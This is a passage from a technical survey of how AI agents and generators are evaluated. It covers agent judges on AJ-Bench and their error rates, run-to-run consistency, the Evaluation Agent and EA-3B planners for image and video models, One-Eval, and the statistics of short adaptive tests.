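The 13-point average also depends on Shi and colleagues' choice to weight all seven categories equally. The three office programs make up three-sevenths of the score but only a fifth of the trajectories, and GPT-5 mini improved most on those programs, by 18 to 31 points. Weighting the gains by number of trajectories lowers its average to about 9.5 points, while DeepSeek's stays near 14.

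More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did about equally well with its thinking mode on or off. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit on DeepSeek's rounds of tool use, its scores rose in every category they tried, with the steepest gains when the limit was low. Word and PowerPoint tasks benefited most from a long inspection.

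The software around the model also affected the scores. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the judge with ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. DeepSeek's PowerPoint score rose from 83 to 95, but GPT-5 mini's score on broad web searches dropped from 66 to 51, ten points below its score without tools.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

F1 favours lenient judges, whereas the alignment rate on DevAI favoured strict ones. Half of the office trajectories are successes, so a judge that passed every trajectory would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. GPT-5 mini without tools scored only 45% on PowerPoint because it rejected two-thirds of the successful trajectories. Giving it tools cut that share to 29% and raised its F1 to 76%, but hardly changed the share of unsuccessful trajectories it passed.

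The two kinds of error are therefore worth separating. For DeepSeek they were as follows.

| Task category | Failed work that the judge passed: without → with tools | Good work that the judge failed: without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| In-depth web search | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
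| PowerPoint | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Word | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Excel | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

Tools made judges less likely to fail correct work in every category, as the agent's inspection had on DevAI, but helped much less with the problem of passing bad work. Even after inspecting the files, DeepSeek passed half of the file tasks that the target had failed, and on in-depth web searches it passed more bad work with tools than without. One likely reason is that a judge can easily find an expected file or a supporting page, but has to search everything to rule out defects. The judge that checked a list of dates against only some of the source files is an example.

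Which error matters more depends on how the verdicts are used. A developer who wants a rough ranking of two agents can accept lenient grading if it is equally lenient to both. Someone who uses the verdicts to approve software or as a reward in training can't accept it, because the target would get credit for half of its failures.

The file and database tasks also allow a direct comparison between an agent judge and a fixed scoring rule, because a script already checks their outcomes. Shi and colleagues used the script's verdicts, corrected by hand, as the reference. An agent judge that gets a large share of these cases wrong is a poor replacement for the script. Its accuracy on them is useful mainly for predicting how well it would judge similar tasks that have no script.

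### Where agent judges have no general advantage

A survey by You and colleagues compared five agent judges with three model judges that reason at length before they choose. It used three older benchmarks, RewardBench (2,985 items), RM-Bench (1,237) and JudgeBench (620). For each item, the judge has to pick the better of two written answers. The questions cover chat, safety, mathematics, code and general knowledge. The researchers copied some scores from the original papers and ran the published code to get the rest.

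| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agent | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agent | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agent | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agent | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Model | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Model | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Model | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

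TIR-Judge, which can run code while it judges, came first on two benchmarks. The other four agent judges trailed all three model judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, often by a wide margin. You et al. conclude that there is "no uniform agentic advantage".

The table is only weak evidence that tools themselves don't help. Nearly all the judges use small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they don't all share the same base model. The three model judges were specially trained for judging, while Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent ran on a general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, so a gap between two rows may reflect training more than tools. AJ-Bench avoids this problem by changing only the tools.

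Even so, there is good reason to expect smaller gains here. If two answers solve the same equation in different ways, everything needed to find the mistake is on the page. A calculator may help, but a careful reader doesn't need one. When a target reports that it has moved a set of files, as with the saved chart, the decisive evidence is outside the text. You et al. add cases that depend on a fact the judge doesn't know. AJ-Bench consists largely of such cases, because Shi et al. left out search tasks with short, easily checked answers. Its 13-point gain is an estimate for work that needs inspection, and would be too high for a general mix of questions.

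### A test of access to evidence

If missing evidence causes the difference, a judge should improve when it receives that evidence, and only on the questions that the evidence settles. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) includes results that can be used to check this. The researchers graded recorded work by two Amazon agents that answer questions about supply-chain data, such as the forecast demand for a product category. Of 72 cases, 33 contained at least one failure.

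Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every case through two evaluation programs. Strands Evals gave it the full trace, with every tool call and result. PromptFoo gave it the agent's answer and some added text, such as the database query. The judge could not look for more information in either setup, so both were model judges by the definition used here.

| Measure | Full trace | Answer and added text |
|---|---|---|
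| Failures caught | 91% | 88% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 10.3% | 48.7% |
| F1 for detecting failures | 0.90 | 0.716 |
| Database-query errors caught | 89% | 89% |
| Errors in the choice of tools caught | 89% | 11% |

The two versions did equally well on database queries, because both could see the query. They performed differently when judging whether the agent had used the right tools, which only the trace records. The judge with less evidence also flagged about half of the sound cases as unsupported by data, because it saw a description of each tool's result, not the figures themselves. The two versions used different grading prompts, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of evidence, but a difference in prompts is unlikely to produce this pattern.

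Like the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, this result supports giving judges complete records more than it supports using agents as judges. A model judge may get most of the benefit from a saved trace, unless the trace leaves out the final state or is too long to read at once.

The study also shows that human reference labels can be wrong. A domain expert first passed nine of the cases, then relabelled them as failures after one of the judges flagged them. In five, a database query contained a filter it should not have had but still returned correct results. In the other four, the agent misread the direction of a statistic and called a biased forecast well calibrated, and the expert accepted its account. Because changing labels after seeing the judges' verdicts tends to favour the judges, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis without those nine cases and found little difference.

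### Whether a second run gives the same verdict

A judge that is accurate on average can still give different verdicts on the same work. Zhang and colleagues tested this by grading 20 recorded cases per agent five times with each of three language models. On average, all five runs gave the same pass or fail verdict in 82% of cases when the judge was given the full trace, and in 92% when it was given the answer and added text. At 82%, about nine verdicts in a suite of 50 cases can change between runs even though the work is the same.

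The ten-point difference cannot all be attributed to the fuller evidence, because PromptFoo ran its judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's output, while Strands Evals used the models' default setting. The choice of model mattered more. With the full trace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in about 92% of cases on average and Qwen3 32B in about 70%. When Qwen3 graded style, it gave the same verdict all five times in only a fifth of the cases. Many of the reversals came from scores close to the pass mark, where a small change was enough to flip the verdict.

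Those figures come from judges that read a fixed record. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently an agent judge reaches the same decision when it opens folders and chooses what to read. The judge had the unusual task of comparing two sets of plans and code for evaluating another AI agent, then picking the better set or declaring a tie. One of the two sets often came from the team's own system, EvalAgent. Claude Opus 4.5 made 40 such comparisons three times each. All three runs agreed in 76.3% of cases, and any two runs agreed in 84.2% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as the judge instead, reached the same outcome as Opus in 86.6% of cases.

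These percentages may not apply to pass-or-fail grading, where the judge has only two possible verdicts and a requirement to check against. Given these percentages, though, an agent judge is unlikely to repeat its verdicts as reliably as a script.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the judge with three experts, who spent an average of 68 minutes per case. The judge chose the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of 40 cases. On the five separate qualities that make up the overall result, such as the relevance of the chosen metrics, it matched them in 150 of 200 verdicts, or 75%. Zhou and colleagues also report that the experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons. This figure probably refers to the separate verdicts, since 79.5% is exactly 159 of 200 but not a whole number of the 40 cases. If so, a judge that always chose EvalAgent would have matched the experts more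 often than Opus did.

Averages over many cases are steadier than single verdicts, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions partly cancel out. On AJ-Bench, the overall F1 of both tool-using judges varied by less than two points across three runs. Scores for individual categories were less stable. DeepSeek scored 83 on PowerPoint, based on 42 trajectories, with a 95% confidence interval of 67 to 99. That interval reflects only the variation between runs, and a different choice of tasks would add more variation.

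Zhang and colleagues consider consistency of 82% to 92% too low for a system that automatically approves or blocks software releases, but good enough to help developers find recurring faults. A simple remedy is to run the judge three times and take the majority verdict. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the two agreement figures together imply that three runs almost always produced a majority. Running the judge three times triples the cost, however, and doesn't correct errors that the judge repeats in every run, such as misreading the same file in the same way.

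## How an adaptive tester chooses its next test

An agent judge starts with finished work, so it only has to choose what to inspect. An adaptive tester also has to choose what the target attempts next and when to stop. Evaluation Agent, which tests image and video generators, is a well-documented example. Zhang and colleagues presented it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. In August 2026, *Open Evaluation Agent* added a small planning model that can run without a commercial AI service.

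The user names a generator and asks a question about it in plain language. Zhang and colleagues compiled 100 such questions, starting from ones they gathered in a user study. Sixty are general, such as "How well can it visualize my idea from my words?", and forty concern a particular use, such as drawing game characters with detailed armour. Of 43 people surveyed, 29 cared more about whether a generator met their own needs than about its general performance. A fixed benchmark can help them only if it happens to cover those needs.

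### Propose, sample, score and observe

Two agents share the work of planning. The Plan Agent decides what to test and reads the results, and the PromptGen Agent turns each decision into prompts, the written instructions from which the generator makes an image or video. In the main experiments, both ran on GPT-4o. An evaluation goes as follows:

1. The system starts with the user's question and an empty record.
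2. The Plan Agent reads the question and the record. If it needs more evidence, it names one sub-aspect to test and gives its reason. If not, it goes to step 7.
3. The PromptGen Agent selects or writes a few prompts for that sub-aspect, usually three to nine, and explains its choices.
4. The target generates an image or video from each prompt.
5. A scoring tool measures each sample, or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) answers questions about it.
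6. The system adds the results to the record. It returns to step 2 unless it has reached the maximum number of rounds, in which case it halts.
7. The Plan Agent explains why the evidence is sufficient and writes an answer to the user's question.

Zhang and colleagues write v = G(c) for the sample v that a generator G makes from a prompt c, and y = e(v, c) for the result when a tool e evaluates that sample. Evaluation Agent chooses the prompts and the tool afresh in each round, on the basis of the record so far. Let q be the user's question, H_r the record after round r, and C_r and e_r the prompts and tool for that round. Then:

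(C_r, e_r) ~ π(· | q, H_(r−1))

H_r = H_(r−1) together with the pair (c, e_r(G(c), c)) for every prompt c in C_r

As before, π is the policy that selects an action, which here consists of the two agents and their instructions. H_0 is empty, so the first round depends only on the question. From the second round on, the target's output influences its test, so two targets may receive different prompts even if the user asks the same question about both.

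The Plan Agent works from scores or written answers, not the images, so it can miss anything the tool did not measure or the questions did not cover. If the PromptGen Agent's only question is whether a bird is holding a leaf, the Plan Agent will probably miss that the bird has three wings.

### From two objects to unusual scenes

In one published run, the question to answer was "How precisely can the user specify object relationships?" It didn't include prompts, a pass mark or a definition of "precisely", so the Plan Agent had to break it down.

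The Plan Agent began with simple spatial relationships between two objects. A prompt might ask for a cup on a table. The target handled these scenes, and more of them would have added little, so the Plan Agent asked for three or more objects, where the target can get each object right and still put one in the wrong place. The target managed moderately complex scenes too, so the Plan Agent turned to unusual and imaginative arrangements, which are less likely to have appeared in its training data.

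Over the run, the vision-language model's answers showed that the target got common arrangements right but sometimes missed finer details, for example when a bird was supposed to have a leaf in its beak or a ladder was supposed to touch the ground. The Plan Agent concluded that the target was reliable for simple and moderately complex relationships, but less reliable for very detailed or unconventional ones.

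A user can act on that answer more easily than on a single percentage. Someone who wants a picture of a lamp beside a sofa can go ahead and use the model, while someone illustrating a surreal story should expect to try several times. An average over easy and hard prompts would hide this difference unless the benchmark also reported scores for each level of difficulty.

The run is weaker evidence for the value of adapting. A human designer could have written the same three levels in advance, since moving from easy to hard is the obvious plan. Adapting would have mattered more if the target had failed with two objects. The Plan Agent could then have stayed at that level and tested "on", "under" and "behind" separately to find out which relationship caused the failure. One run in which the target did well at first can't show whether the agent would have done this.

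The failures may also come from the target's trouble with small objects, such as a leaf in a beak, rather than with relationships between objects. A prompt for a large leaf beside the bird would help separate these explanations. The conclusion groups "detailed" and "unconventional" scenes, although a user may want only one of them.

In a second published run, the user asks whether a generator can make variations of an existing artwork while keeping its style. The Plan Agent first checks whether the target can reproduce basic artistic styles, an ability the next round depends on, and then whether it can keep a style while changing details of the picture. *Open Evaluation Agent* describes two general ways to follow up: testing other kinds of content, or testing harder cases of the same kind.

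### Benchmark prompts or new prompts

Evaluation Agent has two modes, which differ in where its prompts and scores come from. The restricted mode uses an existing benchmark, either VBench for video or T2I-CompBench for images. These benchmarks separately score several qualities, or dimensions, such as how smoothly things move or whether each object has the right colour. The open mode doesn't use a benchmark.

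| | Restricted mode | Open mode |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | How good are the target's videos aesthetically? | Can the target keep an artist's style while changing details? |
| Prompts | Selected from the benchmark's official list | Written by the PromptGen Agent |
| Scoring | A benchmark tool that the Plan Agent selects | A vision-language model answers questions that the PromptGen Agent writes with each prompt |
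| Result | One of five performance bands, with an explanation | A written answer |
| Possible check | Compare the band with the full benchmark's result | Ask people to test the target and judge the answer |

The five bands run from "Very Low" to "Very High". Zhang and colleagues based them on the distribution of benchmark scores, using the scores of 42 models on VBench's public leaderboard for dimensions that report a percentage. They gave the Plan Agent the band boundaries and a definition of each dimension, so it could interpret a score without having to decide what counts as good.

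The restricted mode is partly a fixed benchmark, because the agent only selects among existing prompts and tools. Researchers can therefore measure how often a short test agrees with the full benchmark, but the measured accuracy applies only to this mode. In the open mode, one agent writes both the test and the questions used to mark it, and a vision-language model answers those questions. An unclear prompt, a badly chosen question or a wrong answer could each make a good generator look bad.

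The open mode still has an advantage in what it can measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that CLIPScore, a common tool for comparing a picture with its caption, measures general similarity but does not detect changes in the number of objects. If the user asks whether a generator can draw exactly five apples, a direct question to a vision-language model is more useful, provided the model can count them.

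*ManipEvalAgent* applies the same kind of loop to programs that control robots handling objects, working in small batches and planning each round from the results so far. It writes code to set up tasks in a simulator and score them, rather than prompts for pictures. This widens the choice of tests, but a bug in the evaluator's code can look like a mistake by the robot.

### When the tester stops

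Evaluation Agent has no numerical rule for deciding that it has enough evidence. The Plan Agent stops when it believes it can answer the question, and its instructions require it to explain why. The maximum number of rounds is a separate limit that applies whether or not the agent is ready. If T_a is the round after which the Plan Agent would choose to stop and T_max is the limit, the evaluation ends after round

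T = min(T_a, T_max)

A report of the result should state whether the agent stopped by itself or reached the limit. An agent that stops by itself has judged the evidence sufficient, perhaps wrongly. Reaching the limit means only that the agent used up the testing it was allowed, so the question may still be open.

Because each round is small, an agent can easily stop too soon. Suppose a generator places two objects correctly 70% of the time. It will get three prompts in a row right about 34% of the time, so an agent that took three successes as proof of competence would often be wrong. With nine prompts, the chance falls to about 4%. Explaining why the evidence is sufficient doesn't change these probabilities. Some adaptive tests that draw on a fixed question bank avoid the problem by stopping only when a statistical model's margin of error is small enough.

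The language model used as the planner also affects how much evidence the agent collects. With GPT-4o, Evaluation Agent averaged 23 to 26 samples per question, depending on the generator. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same settings, it averaged 11 to 18. A team that replaces the planner halfway through a series of evaluations may therefore change the length of its tests without meaning to.

### How the loop fails

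Zhang and colleagues also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro as the planner, but it often failed to complete a meaningful evaluation. The published examples show three faults.

When a user asked about a video generator's aesthetics, Gemini chose the "Subject Consistency" tool, even though its instructions described every tool. That tool measures whether a person or object keeps the same appearance throughout a video. An ugly video can score well on it, so Gemini could read the score correctly and still give the user the wrong answer.

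In another run, Gemini's second proposal was identical to its first, including the reason it gave. Repeating a test can make an estimate more precise by adding samples, but Gemini repeated this one without taking into account the results it had just received. It kept repeating the proposal until the system's limit halted the run, and it never wrote a final answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro may have given too little weight to instructions at the start of a long prompt. This is a guess, and it seems to conflict with their own remark that information at the beginning of a prompt benefits from early processing. The model dates from 2024, so its frequent failures are a poor guide to how often current planners fail.

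*Open Evaluation Agent* also lists stopping too early as a possible failure. This is probably harder to notice than an endless loop, because the run ends normally and produces a fluent summary. To detect it, a reader has to check how many samples support each claim and whether the agent tried any hard cases.

Apart from the limit on rounds, the main safeguard is the reason the Plan Agent writes before each action and before stopping. A person can use these reasons to trace an odd conclusion to the round where it began, but they don't prevent the error. Ordinary code could prevent some errors, for example by rejecting a proposal that exactly repeats the last one. Zhang and colleagues found that even the best language models of the time sometimes struggled to compare numbers, and they suggest leaving such comparisons to an external tool. In the restricted mode, a few lines of code could place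 every score in the correct band.

### Training EA-3B on recorded runs

Evaluation Agent originally depended on commercial language models accessed over the internet. *Open Evaluation Agent* describes EA-3B, a planner with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), small enough for users to run themselves. Running a local copy makes an evaluation easier to repeat later, because the copy stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a company can update or withdraw its model.

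The researchers taught EA-3B to imitate recorded evaluations by the larger planner. Suppose a recorded run has three rounds and a final summary. The researchers split it into four training records:

- The question alone, with the first reasoning step and tool choice as the correct response.
- The question and the first results, with the second reasoning step and tool choice as the response.
- The question and the results of two rounds, with the third reasoning step and tool choice as the response.
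- The question and all the results, with the final summary as the response.

EA-3B is thus trained to make each decision using only the evidence available at that point. The full set contains 10,042 records, of which 7,494 end in a tool choice and 2,548 in a summary. If every run produced one summary, the average run had just under three rounds. The records cover 15 VBench tools.

Before training, the researchers filtered the runs twice. They first used the stored scores to remove runs whose generated videos had very little to do with the prompts. They then gave a model judge the question, prompts, videos, tool results and the planner's reasoning. They discarded a run if the judge found that the planner had invented details, overlooked an obvious failure or drawn a conclusion that did not fit the scores.

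The second filter should make the examples more trustworthy, to the extent that the judge is accurate. The first may have a drawback. A video that ignores its prompt can be a sign of a bad generator, which an evaluator needs to recognise, and removing the worst of these videos gives EA-3B fewer examples to learn from.

The researchers trained EA-3B by adjusting all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an existing open model. They went through the records three times in batches of 64, for about 470 updates. This is a small training run for a language model, but it was enough to teach EA-3B the format and sequence of an evaluation. The training rewarded agreement with the recorded decision, even when a different test would have been more informative. It therefore pushed EA-3B to copy the larger planner's choices, including when to stop.

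The training records came from tests of four video generators. EA-3B could still evaluate three generators that were not in the records, but it placed them in the correct performance band less often. The researchers also prepared 986 records from image evaluations but did not use them to train this version. Its training covered only the restricted mode for video, and the open-mode runs on object relationships and artistic style used a commercial model as the planner.

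### One-Eval chooses the tests beforehand

*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing language models, also starts from a request in plain language, but it uses an agent to assemble fixed benchmarks. It adapts the test to the user's request before the target answers anything and doesn't change it afterwards, so it is not an adaptive tester in the sense used here.

In one published run of One-Eval, a user asks for broad coverage of general knowledge and a check on "some light reasoning". The system turns the request into a short list of topics and constraints, then searches a collection of 77 benchmarks that its developers already have running. If too few match, it searches Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets. For this request, it proposes MMLU, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, which cover knowledge and common sense, and two sets of mathematics problems,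 GSM8K and MATH-500.

The user can approve the list, edit it, change the request or add a private dataset. This review matters here because One-Eval found a benchmark on the right topic but at the wrong level. MATH-500 consists of competition problems, which few people would call light reasoning. The user could remove it, but someone who relies on One-Eval for knowledge of the benchmarks might not notice the mismatch.

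One-Eval then prepares each dataset. It chooses which portion to use, preferably the one reserved for testing, and identifies the question and answer columns. TruthfulQA has no test portion, so One-Eval uses the validation portion and records why. After the target has answered, other parts of the system choose measures, calculate the scores and write a report with examples of failures.

Shen and colleagues gave One-Eval 100 requests and let it prepare each evaluation without human help, stopping just before the target would have started.

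| Stage completed | Requests |
|---|---|
| Understood the request and found at least one candidate benchmark | 99 |
| Also chose the correct portion and columns of the data | 85 |
| Also identified the type of task and recommended measures | 84 |

The median request took 11.4 minutes. The 99% figure is easy to reach, since one candidate is enough, even a poor one. The drop to 85% is more worrying, because some of these errors would crash the program but others would let it run and produce a meaningless score. None of the three figures measures how often the selected benchmarks suited the request, which is what a user most needs the system to judge.

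One-Eval saves the approved list, the settings, and the dataset versions where available, so a team can run the same test on any number of targets and repeat it later. The tradeoff is that it can't follow up on unexpected results. If a target fails most of the GSM8K problems that involve percentages, the report may show the pattern, but One-Eval will not write more percentage problems to find the cause.

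## What a short adaptive test saves, and how closely it matches the full benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared Evaluation Agent's results with those of the full benchmarks, running it in restricted mode, which allows only a benchmark's own prompts and scoring tools. Each result places a generator in one of the five performance tiers. They tested four video generators (Latte-1, ModelScope, VideoCrafter-0.9 and VideoCrafter-2) on 15 dimensions of VBench, and four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on four dimensions of T2I-CompBench. They repeated each combination of generator and dimension ten times, for 600 video trials and 160 image trials.

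### Time and samples

The full benchmark took 2,557 minutes and 4,355 videos to test Latte-1 on all 15 dimensions, an average of 170 minutes and 290 videos per dimension. Evaluation Agent answered a question about one dimension in 15 minutes with 25 videos, which is about 11 times faster. Dividing the benchmark's total time by the agent's 15 minutes would overstate the speedup as a factor of 170, because the benchmark tests all 15 dimensions in that time. Asking the agent about all 15 would take about 225 minutes and 375 videos, or about 9% of the benchmark's time and videos.

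| Generator | Benchmark, average per dimension | Evaluation Agent, per question | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latte-1 | 170 min, 290 videos | 15 min, 25 videos | 11 |
| ModelScope | 77 min, 290 videos | 6 min, 23 videos | 13 |
| VideoCrafter-0.9 | 97 min, 290 videos | 9 min, 24 videos | 11 |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 284 min, 290 videos | 24 min, 23 videos | 12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 141 min, 3,000 images | 5 min, 26 images | 28 |
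| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 196 min, 3,000 images | 6 min, 26 images | 33 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 386 min, 3,000 images | 8 min, 26 images | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 353 min, 3,000 images | 7 min, 25 images | 50 |

For video, nearly all of the saving comes from using fewer samples, since Latte-1 needs about 35 seconds per video under either method. For images, the agent's own planning takes up a larger share of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 needs about 3 seconds per image, so generating 26 images takes little more than one of the five minutes. As a result, the number of images falls by a factor of 115, but the time falls by a factor of only 28.

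A slow planner can cancel out the time saved by a shorter test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner instead of GPT-4o, the agent needed only 11 videos to test VideoCrafter-2, but took 26 minutes instead of 24. On Stable Diffusion 3.0, it used 13 images instead of 25, but took 16 minutes instead of 7. These figures exclude language model fees.

The average of 290 videos per dimension understates the saving for someone with a single question. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, made five videos from each prompt. According to *SoftCache* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generators, 100 of VBench's 946 prompts are for human action, and one prompt may serve several dimensions. A developer who wants only the human-action score therefore needs 500 videos with VBench and 25 with the agent, a twentieth as many. For someone who wants every dimension, the agent reduces the number of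 videos by a smaller factor, about 11, because VBench can use the same video for several dimensions.

### Accuracy compared with guessing

*Open Evaluation Agent* reports overall accuracy in two forms. Exact accuracy is the share of trials in which the agent chose the same tier as the full benchmark. Within-one accuracy also counts a neighbouring tier as correct. The last two rows of the table are baselines calculated by assuming that all five tiers are equally common.

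| Method | VBench: exact / within one | T2I-CompBench: exact / within one |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Agent with GPT-4o | 44.8% / 81.3% | 53.8% / 96.3% |
| Evaluation Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.5% / 77.2% | 54.4% / 100% |
| Random guessing | 20% / 52% | 20% / 52% |
| Always answering "Moderate" | 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% |

A random guess among the five tiers is exactly right 20% of the time. It is within one tier 40% of the time if the true tier is at either end of the scale, where only two of the five answers count, and 60% of the time if it is one of the middle three. Averaged over the five tiers, that is (2 × 40% + 3 × 60%) / 5 = 52%. Always answering "Moderate" requires no generated videos and is within one tier for the three middle tiers, or 60% of the time.

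Against these baselines, 81.3% is a moderate result, about halfway between the 60% from always giving the same answer and a perfect score. The exact accuracy of 44.8% is about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The agent clearly learns something about the generators, but in more than half of the trials it put them in a different tier than the full benchmark did.

The baselines would change if the tiers were not equally common. For example, if all 16 combinations of image generator and dimension belonged in the middle three tiers, always answering "Moderate" would be within one tier 100% of the time, which is better than 96.3%. Reports of tier accuracy should therefore include how many targets the benchmark put in each tier.

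The 600 video trials also provide less evidence than 600 independent trials would, because they are repeats of 60 combinations. Based on the spread of the 60 results, the 44.8% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The three-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude is too small to show that either is the better planner.

In the same results, the agent gave at least two different tiers over the ten trials for 58 of the 60 combinations. It matched the benchmark every time on the other two, ModelScope's imaging quality and VideoCrafter-0.9's subject consistency. A developer who runs the agent once on each of two generators could easily see a one-tier difference that a second run would reverse.

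Some errors were consistent, however. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on texture binding (whether each object has the requested texture), the agent was off by one tier in all ten trials. Chance would probably have produced at least one exact match, so the cause is more likely a bias in how the agent chose prompts or read the scores.

### How far nine prompts can be off

The agent's worst dimensions were mostly those where each sample simply passes or fails, such as whether a person in the video performs the requested action. If a generator's true success rate is p and the tester draws n independent samples, the standard error of the measured rate is:

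SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one. When the true rate is 80%, the standard error is as follows.

| Samples | Standard error | Range that covers about 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 9, the most the agent normally uses in one round | 13 points | 54% to 100% |
| 30 | 7 points | 66% to 94% |
| 290, the benchmark's average per dimension | 2 points | 75% to 85% |

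With nine samples, this generator has a 13% chance of a perfect score and a 9% chance of scoring 56% or less. An agent could therefore place it near the top or near the bottom without any mistake in planning or arithmetic. Several rounds reduce the error, but the standard error is still 8 points with 25 samples.

A test of nine prompts hardly distinguishes generators with similar scores. When Huang and colleagues tested four generators on human action, ModelScope scored 92.4%, an early VideoCrafter 93.0% and LaVie 96.8%. A generator with a true rate of 92.4% passes nine prompts in a row 49% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96.8% does so 75% of the time.

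On human action, the agent placed Latte-1 within one tier in only one trial out of ten, ModelScope in four and VideoCrafter-0.9 in three. Random guessing would probably do better. One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues based the tiers on the scores of 42 models, which may have put the boundaries close together near 100%. If most of those models score above 95%, a generator that scores 92% belongs in a low tier, but a short run of successes would put it in the highest.

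The short test also matched the full benchmark poorly on object class, which checks whether the requested kind of object appears. The share of trials within one tier of the full result ranged from 50% for Latte-1 and ModelScope to 100% for VideoCrafter-2. The match was much closer on aesthetic quality, with every trial within one tier and 60% to 90% exactly right. Aesthetic quality is scored on a scale, so each video provides more information than a pass or fail would.

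Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by raising the limit to 30 prompts for Latte-1 and ModelScope on four pass-or-fail dimensions: human action, scene, colour and object class.

| Generator | Default: exact / within one | 30 prompts: exact / within one |
|---|---|---|
| Latte-1 | 25.0% / 42.5% | 27.5% / 65.0% |
| ModelScope | 7.5% / 52.5% | 20.0% / 60.0% |

The larger samples helped, most of all for Latte-1 on human action, where within-one accuracy rose from 10% to 60%. But accuracy averaged over the two generators was still only 24% exact and 63% within one, hardly better than always answering "Moderate". *Open Evaluation Agent* concludes that more prompts stabilise the rough estimate but do not fix errors near the boundaries between tiers.

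Adapting the test can also introduce errors. Suppose half of a dimension's prompts are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 65% success rate, so the full benchmark gives 80%. An agent that tries three easy prompts and then six hard ones should expect a score of 75%. The agent learns something useful about the hard prompts, but the unweighted average of its results no longer estimates the benchmark score. Correcting this requires knowing each prompt's difficulty, which calibrated question banks provide.

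### EA-3B on familiar and new generators

EA-3B, the small planner trained to imitate recorded runs, did almost as well as GPT-4o on the four video generators in its training records. Its accuracy was 41.3% for exact matches and 77.3% within one tier. On three generators not in those records, these figures fell to 31.1% and 64.9%. The results for each generator, averaged over the 15 dimensions, make the cause of this drop less clear.

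| Generator | In the training records? | Exact | Within one tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latte-1 | Yes | 37% | 69% |
| ModelScope | Yes | 29% | 66% |
| VideoCrafter-0.9 | Yes | 64% | 86% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | Yes | 35% | 88% |
| Show-1 | No | 21% | 64% |
| CogVideoX-2B | No | 38% | 61% |
| CogVideoX-5B | No | 35% | 69% |

The two versions of VideoCrafter account for most of EA-3B's higher accuracy on generators it had seen before. It was about as accurate on CogVideoX-5B, which it had not seen, as on Latte-1, which it had. With so few generators, the lower accuracy on new ones could be due to their unfamiliarity or to some generators being easier to rate than others. Either way, a within-one accuracy of about 65% on new generators is poor for a tool that would mainly be used to test them.

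EA-3B was weak on the same dimensions as the larger planner. Across all seven generators, its within-one accuracy was 97% for overall consistency and 90% for temporal style, such as camera movement, but 43% for human action and 36% for object class. On VideoCrafter-0.9, it was at least two tiers off in all ten human-action trials. A random guesser would do that less than 1% of the time, so a systematic error is again more likely than bad luck.

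A local planner also doesn't speed up the generator. The median evaluation with EA-3B took under 2 minutes for ModelScope but 144 minutes for Show-1. Those times come from a separate set of saved runs with a different mix of tools, so they don't show whether EA-3B plans faster than GPT-4o.

### The missing comparison with a random subset

Evaluation Agent uses fewer samples than the full benchmark and chooses them adaptively. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to draw 25 samples at random from the same dimension's prompts, score them with the same tools and place the average in the same tiers. If the resulting tier matched the benchmark's as often as the agent's does, choosing samples adaptively would not have improved accuracy. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Open Evaluation Agent* reports such a comparison.

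*K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It ranks image and video generators by comparing their output with that of existing ones. The system selects comparisons that are likely to be informative, mainly against generators of similar strength, and stops when the uncertainty of its estimate falls below a threshold. It gave the image generator FLUX.1-dev a score of 28.86 after 81 comparisons. Running all 500 comparisons without adaptive selection gave nearly the same score, 28.79, but 81 randomly chosen comparisons might have come just as close.

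Research on shortening fixed benchmarks has compared selection methods with random subsets of the same size, which are hard to beat. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing items on 70 benchmarks. On the 16 benchmarks that combine text with images or other media, scores from a random tenth of the items differed from the full result by an average of 2.9 points. The paper's own method, which draws many random subsets and uses a few trial models to pick the most representative, reduced this to 2.6 points. Some more elaborate methods did worse than random sampling. However, a random subset occasionally gives a large error because its items happen to be unusually easy or hard.

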